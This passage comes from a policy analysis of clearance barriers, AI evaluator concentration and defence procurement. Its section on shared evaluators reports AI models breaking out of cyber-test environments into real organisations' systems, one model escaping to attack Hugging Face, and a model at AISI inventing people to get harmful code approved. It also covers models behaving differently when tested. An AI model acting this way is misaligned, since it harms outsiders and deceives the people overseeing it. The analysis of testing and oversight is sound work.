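| Citizenship rule only | 12 | 12 | 216 | 60% |
| One-year wait only | 3 | 20 | 156 | 43% |
| Both | 3 | 12 | 108 | 30% |

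On this contract, the wait removes more work than the citizenship rule. Halving the wait would raise the work available under both restrictions from 108 person-months to 162. But the wait alone removes 204 person-months however long the contract runs, while the citizenship rule alone removes eight every month, so the citizenship rule removes more on contracts longer than about two years. The calculation also treats the specialists as interchangeable. If the team's only two virologists are among the eight non-citizens, the team would lose much more than a tenth of its ability to test for biological risk.

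### What a firm pays before it earns anything

MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the Pentagon funded, is the most detailed account of what American firms go through to be vetted. MITRE collected evidence from 105 organisations between July and November 2025. The report's larger figure of 6,734 companies counts the firms that trade groups and security advisers represent. Contractors have an interest in lighter rules, so they may have exaggerated some burdens. Only five of the organisations were from outside defence contracting, so the study probably missed many firms that gave up.

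A firm's first problem is finding a sponsor. To show that the firm needs to see secrets, the sponsor usually relies on a Pentagon form called the DD-254, which sets out the secret information a contractor will handle and how to protect it. Agencies may issue the form with the tender documents, but firms of all sizes told MITRE that agencies rarely issue it before awarding the contract. A newcomer may therefore be unable to prove that it needs clearance until it has won the contract, yet an agency in a hurry has a good reason to choose a firm that is already cleared.

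Officials could break this circle by sponsoring bidders, but six of MITRE's interviewees suggested that contracting staff often don't know how, don't have time or prefer to leave sponsorship to the big contractors. These contractors have reasons to choose subcontractors that already hold clearance. Smaller firms said that working under a big contractor reduced their profit and could give the contractor access to their intellectual property.

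The next step is the facility clearance. DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*. Firms complained to MITRE that the agency points out errors one at a time. Foreign ownership adds more delay. Reviewing it and setting up any measures to limit the foreign owner's influence commonly takes 40 weeks or more, which is a serious problem for an AI start-up with international investors.

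DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of firms within 14 days of receiving their packages. That would greatly speed up vetting for firms that submit a package, but it wouldn't help a firm that can't find a sponsor.

Work with the most sensitive intelligence also requires an approved secure room, known as a SCIF. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that approval of secure facilities takes 12 to 18 months. Companies can share an existing room instead, but that also requires permission. The four companies that gave MITRE figures waited ten weeks on average for it, and other firms reported waits of up to a year. One company's military customer was willing to share a suitable room in the same building, but DCSA refused, so the company had to build another. Small subcontractors often depend on the main contractor's rooms, and one told MITRE that it would have "no way to do the work" if the contractor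 refused access.

The firm's computers also need approval. DCSA authorises a contractor's classified system in 64 days on average, within its 90-day limit. Connecting to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for SECRET information, involves several organisations and frequently takes two years, according to MITRE. By then the contract that required the connection has often ended. Small firms were treated faster after the Anthropic dispute, which suggests that some of these delays are probably avoidable.

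Finally, a cleared firm has to pay security staff to keep records, train employees, prepare for inspections and report changes in ownership or management. If these staff cost $400,000 a year, for example, that is 0.4% of the income of a firm that earns $100 million a year from secret work, but 20% for a firm that earns $2 million.

A firm may also have to pay specialists who can't yet do the secret work. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot program had cut the time for one late step in vetting, approval to see sensitive intelligence, by 60 to 80%. The program let contractors bill for about $100 million more work a year.

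These costs fall hardest on small firms. Government scorecards show that small firms have received roughly a quarter of the Pentagon's eligible contract spending in recent years. But GAO found in 2021 that the number of small firms with Pentagon contracts had fallen by 43% between fiscal 2011 and 2020, even as spending on small firms rose by about 15%. These figures include unclassified contracts, and agencies were also combining many small purchases into larger ones during this period, so it is unclear how much vetting contributed to the decline.

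### Work that nobody can read

A secret contract still brings in money for a company, but it may do little for an academic's career, because universities hire and promote researchers largely on their published papers. A young researcher on a three-year contract might spend two years on a secret study of whether AI models help people make nerve agents. When she applied for her next job, she would have one year of public work to show, while her competitors would have three. A doctoral student has an even bigger problem, since examiners have to read the thesis.

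Non-profit evaluators also depend on publishing their findings to attract donors, inform the public and put pressure on developers. A group that finds a serious flaw under a secret contract may be able to tell only the agency that hired it, and the agency may decide to do nothing.

Clearance can restrict what researchers publish beyond the secret findings themselves. People who have held clearance often have to submit related writing to officials before publishing it, sometimes long after they leave the job. A biologist who has read a secret assessment of the hardest steps in making a weapon may hesitate to write about those steps even from public sources, because she could have trouble showing where her ideas came from. Some researchers may reasonably decide that they can do more good without clearance.

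Universities are also poorly suited to the clearance process. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that universities work differently from companies and that officials shouldn't force them through the same facility clearance process. Of the academic institutions that answered MITRE's questionnaire, 60% wanted the government to be their main or only sponsor, compared with 30% of small and medium-sized firms. Many AI research groups rely on foreign students, so a professor with clearance might have to leave most of her team out of the project.

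Secret work can still be worthwhile for some academics. A professor with a permanent job can go a year without publishing, and officials may let her publish a testing method if she keeps the test questions secret. Someone who wants to prevent attacks may also value seeing real threat information more than publishing another paper.

### Firms that could qualify but don't bid

AI firms that stay out of defence work don't necessarily object to it. The firms Bowne studied liked the Pentagon as a customer, and he argues that contract law and buying procedures are among the biggest obstacles to recruiting them. He finished the study in February 2023, so it can't show how the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has affected firms' views.

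MITRE had trouble finding firms without recent defence contracts to interview. Many were reluctant to take part because they weren't looking for Pentagon work or saw no benefit in helping. Their absence is some evidence of the problem, but it also makes it hard to know whether clearance, contract terms or lack of interest kept them out of defence work.

A good firm can have sound financial reasons not to bid. Suppose a newcomer would spend $300,000 preparing for clearance and bidding, with a one in four chance of winning. To break even on average, it would need the contract to make at least $300,000 ÷ 0.25 = $1.2 million in profit. A rival that already holds clearance might spend $50,000 on its bid and need $200,000 in profit at the same odds.

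A $5 million testing contract with a 10% profit margin would earn a firm $500,000. If getting cleared costs more than that, the contract would attract a rival that is already cleared but not a newcomer, even if the newcomer were better at testing. The newcomer might still bid if it expected to win several such contracts, because it would pay most of the clearance costs only once.

### Tests and standards that firms can't see

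Deciding whether to bid is even harder when a firm doesn't know what officials will test. GSA's June 2026 draft clause for buying large language models required suppliers to follow "Unbiased AI Principles", but the government had to disclose how it checked compliance only if it used those checks as grounds for ending a contract. The supplier would then pay to remove its model, and the draft set no minimum time for fixing the problem first.

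The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, complained that a supplier could try honestly to comply and still lose its contract because officials interpreted the principles differently. It expected suppliers to charge more to cover this risk. It also thought small firms would be especially likely to stay away, since they often lack the lawyers to interpret vague terms. Many of them adapt models that other companies have released, and they can't check whether the original developer chose its training data with a political aim.

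This is a prediction by an interested group, not evidence that firms have stayed away. The association was also commenting on a draft, so its complaint applies to the final clause only if GSA kept the same terms.

The association accepts that the government has a reason to keep its tests secret, since companies that knew the questions could build their models to pass them. It therefore asks for a general description of the tests, fixed when the contract is signed, rather than the questions. That seems reasonable for political bias, because a supplier can learn which kinds of bias officials will look for without seeing the prompts, and the information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

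Secrecy is easier to justify when officials are testing for dangerous abilities. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that the White House has finished a safety framework for advanced models but doesn't plan to publish it or the criteria for testing them, so only a handful of large AI companies will learn the standards. It accepts that officials mean to protect national security but argues that their secrecy will harm competition and trust. The article is advocacy, but the public letter in September asking the White House to release the framework supports its claim that the framework was still secret.

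An attacker could learn from a detailed framework which abilities worry the government most, and a developer could use it to keep its model just below the level at which officials would step in. If only a handful of companies build models powerful enough for the framework to apply, sharing it only with them excludes few firms today.

But the secrecy could exclude more firms later. A start-up that hopes to build such a model in two years has to plan without knowing the standards, while its larger rivals can ask officials what the standards mean. Small testing firms also can't easily develop and sell a test for a standard they haven't seen.

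### Subjects where cleared people know more

In some subjects, most clearly nuclear weapons, people with security clearances have more expertise than people without them. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, so nearly everyone with practical experience of the subject has held a clearance. If an AI model describes how to build a warhead, an outside physicist may find the answer plausible, but a weapons designer can tell whether it would work. Adding more physicists without clearances wouldn't make up for leaving out the designer.

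Intelligence officers may know which chemical a terrorist group tried to make and why it failed, or how a foreign state broke into a particular network. A test based on such knowledge of real threats could be more realistic than anything an outside expert could write.

Much of the skill with AI models themselves, by contrast, comes from companies and universities where most people don't hold clearance. People there have developed many of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards or finding abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary use. The Pentagon was already far behind the commercial sector in using AI when Bowne wrote his study. Biology falls in between, since scientists publish a great deal about dangerous diseases but governments keep some defence research secret.

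Testing a model for nuclear risk takes expertise in both nuclear weapons and prompting models. A weapons designer can recognise a correct answer but may not know how to get the model to give one. If the model refuses or gives a poor answer, the designer could conclude that it can't produce a correct one, when a tester more skilled at prompting would have obtained it.

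## Does testing by a small circle of evaluators find less?

How much a small circle of evaluators misses depends on how many members it has and how similar their mistakes are. For example, two weapons designers testing a model for nuclear risk might both give up at the same refusal, while a designer and a skilled tester could make up for each other's gaps.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model, knowledge of the threat, skill at testing and independence from the developer, but only some of these require secrecy.

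Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its release, according to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Safety also depends heavily on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. To check these things, an evaluator has to see unfinished models and internal records, and talk to staff. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of evaluation itself.

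Such access requires confidentiality, mostly for commercial reasons. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. A contract can protect most of this information.

Agencies that have knowledge of real threats, however, share it only with cleared people. According to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), in November 2024 the American government set up a task force that pooled several agencies' expertise to test models for national security risks.

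Evaluators can be skilled without working in secret, and their independence is easiest to judge when they work publicly. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they test or depend on it financially. Outsiders can check whether evaluators meet this standard only if they know who the evaluators are and who pays them.

The test questions often need protection from the developer too. But an evaluator that tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer the questions. The developer could hand over the model's weights instead, but then it risks losing them. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by thirty authors, described this problem in August 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the thirty authors knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had openly received a frontier model's weights in order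 to protect a test. They also ran a live trial of a method meant to protect both the questions and the weights. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so it is only limited evidence that the method would work on the largest models.

### Three evaluators with the same blind spot

Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws, and each of three evaluators misses 40 of them. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a particular flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so about six flaws go undetected. If all three use the same method and always miss the same flaws, 40 go undetected, as many as with one evaluator.

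Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the three use a shared method for half of the flaws, so they all find or all miss each one, and work independently on the other half. Then 20 of the 50 flaws in the shared half escape, along with about three of the other 50. Together the evaluators miss 23% of the flaws, more than three times as many as if they were fully independent.

| Number of evaluators | Flaws missed if independent | Flaws missed if they share a method for half | Flaws missed if they always miss together |
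|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 23.2% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 40% |

When three evaluators share a method for half of the flaws, adding more evaluators who share it hardly helps. A fourth reduces the flaws missed from 23.2% to 21.3%, and no number of them can bring that below 20%. A fourth evaluator whose misses are independent of the others' would reduce it to 9.3% (0.4 × 23.2%).

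Even if this outsider missed 90% of the flaws, they would lower the total to 20.9%, which is better than the fourth insider manages. An official who turns away a newcomer for being less skilled than the existing evaluators may therefore be right about the skill and still make the testing worse. The calculation leaves out the work of vetting the newcomer and investigating the false alarms that a weak evaluator raises.

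It's hard to tell from evaluators' reports how alike the evaluators are. Each evaluator in the example finds 60 flaws. Two independent evaluators would share about 36 findings, while two that always miss the same flaws would report identical lists. A developer could easily take identical lists as a sign that nothing was left to find. A better check would be to plant known flaws in a model and compare which ones each evaluator missed.

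### Who tests frontier models now

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that CAISI, its model-testing centre, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, as CIO Dive reported, so it now works with five of the main American developers. It can keep assessing their models after release. The new agreements grew out of earlier voluntary ones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

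An agreement with CAISI may also have commercial value. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that a business that wants federal contracts takes a serious risk if it buys AI from a developer that has no such agreement. That was a prediction, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though the company was working with CAISI at the time.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar access. Developers trust it to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so it can measure what a model can do without them. It has also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on an ongoing basis, not just before a particular launch.

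The best-known private evaluators are the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, runs simulated networks in which developers can test their models' hacking skills. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian summary of a CNBC report. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who heads AI at another start-up, told CNBC that few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models' security, and named METR and Apollo as others that do.

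Evaluators also specialise. If one tests for hacking, another for deception and a third for biological risk, a developer that hires all three has only one evaluator for each danger. The 6.4% figure applies only when all three look for the same flaws.

The circle is smaller than it looks from a list of names, because the same firms work for several clients. For example, Irregular and the AI company Faculty have both worked for AISI under DSIT contracts. Faculty now belongs to the consultancy Accenture and leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic.

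### One testing partner for four rivals

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so, but the test machines could reach the internet. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

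Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that all three cases arose in the test environment of its testing partner, Irregular, or while a model was interacting with that environment. OpenAI (2026) also named Irregular in its account of a similar case. Irregular later confirmed that cases at Meta and Google came from the same issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

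| Developer | When the public learned | Real organisations or sites its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One |
| Meta | First week of August | One |
| Google | Mid-September | Three |

The numbers in the table can't be added up, because models from different developers attacked the same website in some cases.

Some press reports also link Irregular to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that incident was separate and that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments.

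Anthropic looked for break-ins by Claude only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says the company gave a fictional target a name that turned out to match a real website, because of a "human oversight", and that internet access was on by mistake. The company stresses that such cases were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually hundreds of steps into a run. It also says that developers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours, and that monitoring was difficult because a model in a hacking test looks suspicious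 even when it is doing what it should.

Irregular also defends giving models controlled internet access in some tests, since real attackers use the internet. It has promised clearer agreements with customers about how each test works, more manual review of what models do, and a public paper on safer testing.

Outside experts found this account unsatisfying. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total or when it would make its planned improvements.

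Two of Irregular's statements are also hard to reconcile with what its customers disclosed. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. The cases seem to have the unwanted internet access in common. Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing, yet Google didn't confirm its cases until a month later. Irregular did have at least one other affected client, but a week before publishing it had refused to say whether there were any, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

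Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because its model did no damage and stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*.

These events show how a shared evaluator can make a market look more varied than it is. Four rivals each hired outside help, but one wrong setting affected all of them and could also have affected their test results. A customer may need to know months later whether its runs went through a faulty set-up, and ordinary testing contracts don't necessarily give it the right to find out. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* therefore recommends that every evaluation leave a record that would show this.

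A shared evaluator should be more likely to notice rare problems, because it sees every customer's test runs. Suppose each of four developers buys 5,000 test runs, and one run in 10,000 goes wrong. Each developer has a 39% chance of finding at least one bad run in its own records, while the evaluator, with all 20,000 runs, has an 86% chance. Irregular was therefore in the best position to notice the problem, but Anthropic noticed it first. Sharing an evaluator also meant that once Irregular knew, it could warn its other customers quickly, which would have been harder if each had used a different firm with a similar fault.

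A shared evaluator also has less freedom to speak publicly. Irregular says it timed its report out of respect for its customers' own disclosures. That is normal commercial behaviour, but it meant that a customer could delay the full story for everyone by staying silent.

### How alike are real evaluators?

The incidents at Irregular are only indirect evidence about blind spots, because Irregular failed to contain the models, which is different from failing to notice that a model is dangerous. Still, an evaluator that overlooks a fault in its own environment might overlook other things, and four developers would then have the same gap in their results.

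Evaluators can also make similar mistakes without sharing a supplier. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was testing seven models on its own simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model invented people to try to get harmful code approved in a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

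AISI had turned on internet access deliberately, while at Irregular it was on by mistake. Neither had monitoring that could stop a model as soon as it went too far. AISI noticed the problem afterwards, through its general security systems. Anthropic said live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem in its own tests sooner. AISI described its settings as common practice in the field and admitted it had been too slow to reconsider them as models improved. This suggests the two evaluators shared an outdated assumption about how models behave with internet access.

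Testing only finished models is a better example of a shared blind spot, because it directly affects what evaluators find. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in appeared much earlier in development, and Apollo Research argues that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Additional evaluators would also have missed it if they had tested only the finished model.

However, some evidence suggests that fewer evaluators would find less. Mythos 5 was tested both by AISI and in Irregular's environment, and it misbehaved differently in each. In Irregular's environment, it misjudged whether it was in a simulation. In AISI's testing, it tried to deceive real people. AISI said it had never seen a model do this so clearly outside a simulation without being specifically prompted to. A developer that had relied on only one of them would have learned less about its model. But these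 were a few accidental cases in different conditions, so they can't show how much the two evaluators' findings normally overlap.

Even fewer organisations investigate such failures. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then turned to METR to review its own incidents, and AISI said it intended to do the same. METR may well be the best choice each time, but if it tends to overlook a particular kind of cause, all three investigations could miss it.

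### The case for few evaluators

Good testers are scarce, and dividing them among more organisations could make the testing worse. Suppose three evaluators each miss 40% of flaws, and their staff are then spread across six evaluators, who each miss 70% because their teams are smaller. If the evaluators in each group miss flaws independently of one another, the original three together miss 6.4% of flaws, while the six miss 11.8% (0.7 multiplied by itself six times). A wider circle finds more only if it brings in people who weren't already testing, or if the larger teams had been missing the same flaws.

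The material is also dangerous, and the events of July suggest that theft isn't the only risk. A capable model without its usual safeguards can attack outsiders by itself if the test environment has a weakness. Irregular specialises in this work and still made a serious mistake. A less experienced evaluator might do worse, so each new one adds a risk to people who never agreed to take part in a test.

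A small group of evaluators can also apply consistent standards. If one firm tests two models in the same way, a difference between their scores probably reflects the models, whereas a difference between scores from two firms may come from the firms' own methods. A developer could also shop around for a lenient evaluator if there were many to choose from.

This is a better argument for common standards than for a cap. Several evaluators can run the same core test and then add their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies recommend strict limits on which outside addresses a model can reach, ways to shut it down quickly, and independent auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI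 Agent Goes Off-Script*. A newcomer can follow these practices as well as an established firm can. NIST also launched a test programme in July that uses data developers haven't seen, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

A small circle of evaluators is also easily disrupted. In late July Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, AISI stopped the tests related to its incident, and by 4 August Irregular had paused the affected evaluations. AISI later paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pauses were sensible, but developers kept releasing models during those two months, and few other organisations could take over the work.

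### Attempts to widen the circle

Outside researchers have called for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Without it, a researcher who finds a serious flaw may worry about a lawsuit or a closed account. Contracts can also discourage testing. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. They argue that a similar clause in a federal contract would conflict with rules that require agencies to monitor important AI systems.

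Legal protection would help most with models that are already on sale, because anyone can use those. It would add many testers with unusual ideas at little cost. It wouldn't give them unreleased models, internal records or secret threat information, so they couldn't replace evaluators who have that access.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month.

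Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised. He acknowledges that this first phase might lead to more.

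The two companies' lists contain six different organisations, so embedded evaluation has involved more than the usual three. Only METR is on both lists. It could compare how the two companies handle the same risk, if its agreements allow it, but its mistakes would also affect both companies.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away its access at any time. This last point weakens Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. Social ties don't prove bias,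 and METR has been open about them, but people who share a building and a circle of friends may also share assumptions about where to look for problems.

Accenture has no such social ties on record, but it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other large commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

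A large consultancy might bring more staff and a different way of working, while a nonprofit might be harder to influence through other contracts. Using both could make evaluators less likely to make the same mistakes, provided each can publish what it finds.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the three says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators could miss problems that the staff already know about.

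State legislation could also affect the supply of evaluators. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. If the conditions for joining are public and affordable, the registry would vet evaluators without limiting their number, and it could help developers find evaluators outside the usual circle. High registration fees, however, could keep out the small teams most likely to try different approaches.

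Illinois's SB 315 creates a legal duty to commission audits, which gives new firms a reason to enter the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and guaranteed customers would help. But if an audit duty takes effect while only three firms can do the work, those three will have more clients and less time for each, and more developers will depend on the same methods. A state registry also cannot give an auditor federal clearance, so tests that use secret threat information would stay with the few evaluators who already have clearance.

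## How can a buyer keep the security and more of the competition?

Each extra bidder for secret work tends to lower the price and raise the risk of a leak. If a buyer could measure both effects, it could work out how many bidders to invite.

### The best number of bidders

In the earlier example of a year of AI testing, suppliers' costs fall anywhere between £2 million and £5 million, and the expected price with *N* bidders is £(2 + 6/(*N* + 1)) million. If each bidder that sees the secret material has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ᴺ. The ministry's expected total cost is the expected price plus the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would cause.

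Going from *N* bidders to *N* + 1 lowers the expected price by £6/((*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)) million. It raises the chance of a leak by 0.02 × 0.98ᴺ, because a leak by the new bidder changes the outcome only if nobody else leaks. The ministry should keep adding bidders until the next one would add more in expected damage than it saves on the expected price.

If a leak costs £5 million, inviting a seventh bidder saves £107,000 and adds £89,000 of expected damage. An eighth saves £83,000 but adds £87,000, so the best number of bidders is seven. If a leak costs £50 million, a second bidder saves £1 million and adds £980,000 of expected damage, while a third saves £500,000 and adds £960,000, so the best number is two.

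| Bidders who see the secrets | Expected price (£m) | Chance of a leak | Total if a leak costs £5m (£m) | Total if a leak costs £50m (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.0% | 5.10 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.0% | 4.20 | 5.98 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 5.9% | 3.79 | 6.44 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 9.6% | 3.48 | 7.80 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 13.2% | 3.41 | 9.34 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 18.3% | 3.46 | 11.69 |
| 18 | 2.32 | 30.5% | 3.84 | 17.56 |

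With the cheaper leak, the ministry doesn't need to get the number of bidders exactly right, since any number from five to ten costs at most about £70,000 more than the best choice. With the expensive leak, using two bidders instead of one saves only £20,000, and that assumes a lone supplier could charge the full £5 million. If the ministry could bargain that supplier down even slightly, using one would cost less.

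The ministry can open the competition to everyone if bidders see only a version of the work with the secrets removed and the winner alone sees the rest. The chance of a leak then stays at 2% however many firms bid. With 18 bidders and a £50 million leak, the total is £2.32 million plus an expected leak loss of £1 million, or £3.32 million, compared with £5.98 million for two bidders who both see everything. Even if the winner had a 7% chance of leaking, the open competition would still be slightly cheaper.

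Nobody knows most of these inputs well. No reliable breach rate exists for real suppliers, and a leak that helped someone build a weapon could lead to deaths, which officials would struggle to value in pounds. The ministry learns how much suppliers' costs vary only after they bid, and may not learn it even then. The best number of bidders is also sensitive to these guesses. If a leak would cost £5 million, cutting each bidder's chance of leaking to 0.5% raises the best number from seven to fifteen, while spending £200,000 to vet each bidder lowers it to four. The calculation also assumes that every supplier's work is equally good. An official who cites a figure like seven to defend a cap should therefore have to defend each input and explain why the bidders need to see the secrets at all.

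### From JEDI to JWCC

The Pentagon had to choose between one supplier and several when it bought cloud computing for unclassified, secret and top secret work. In July 2018 it asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which could last up to ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. Companies had to meet minimum requirements, known as gates, and only one could win.

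According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), the contracting officer chose a single supplier expecting a better price and believing that managing several contracts would cost more than it was worth. The CIA had hired one cloud supplier in 2013, partly because its staff didn't know enough about cloud computing to connect and secure several. With one supplier, it could also place orders quickly, without a competition for each. Fortune (2020) reported that the Pentagon publicly defended its choice as a way to reduce complexity and security risks. Most of the companies the Pentagon consulted had recommended choosing several suppliers, as GAO noted in its ruling on a protest by Oracle.

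Oracle lost that protest and then lost in court. The judge thought the single award appeared to break a law that requires multiple awards, because the Pentagon couldn't have fixed prices for services it had yet to identify. But Oracle had failed one of the security gates, so it would have lost anyway, according to Federal News Network. The judge also accepted that security concerns "would ratchet up" with more winners. The inspector general, however, later found the single award lawful and reasonable.

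Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, and a court halted the work the following February. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, four years after conceiving it. Lawsuits, congressional inquiries and other delays had kept it from starting, according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s Cloud War is (Finally) Nearing Conclusion* (2021).

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) replaced JEDI. The Pentagon invited only four companies to bid, as GovCon Wire's *DOD Invites 4 Companies to Bid on Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* (2021) reported. All four, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle, won places in December 2022. Other companies were shut out, but these four can compete again for each order, whereas JEDI held a single competition for all the work.

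John Sherman, then the Pentagon's technology chief, said officials had designed JEDI when the department's "cloud conversancy" was "less mature", according to Joint Base San Antonio. His explanation fits the CIA's experience. The number of suppliers a buyer can manage securely depends partly on how much its own staff know.

The Pentagon is now choosing suppliers for the Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM), the successor to JWCC. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that the largest part, UCM Core, is open to American hyperscale providers, the companies that run the largest cloud systems.

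| | JEDI | JWCC | UCM Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could bid | Companies that met the gates | Four invited companies | US-based hyperscale providers |
| Winners | One | Four | Several, not yet announced |
| Maximum value | $10 billion | $9 billion | $21.6 billion |
| Maximum length | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Outcome | Cancelled in 2021 | 205 orders by June 2026 | Bids due in October 2026 |

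The orders placed under JWCC by June 2026 could be worth just over $7.2 billion over their full lives, according to MeriTalk's *DISA's Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. The Pentagon has committed only about $1 billion so far, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026), with 55% going to AWS, 28% to Microsoft and 17% to Google and Oracle together. By a measure economists often use, the sum of each firm's squared share, JWCC spending is about as concentrated as if two and a half equal firms shared it.

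Having four suppliers under contract also doesn't guarantee four bids. In 2026 the Missile Defense Agency gave AWS a $398 million order for which official data list one bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The agency's April notice already included the number of the JWCC contract under which AWS later received the order, which suggests officials had chosen AWS by then. By contrast, the Department of the Navy (2026) placed orders with all four suppliers in June, partly to avoid depending on a single network.

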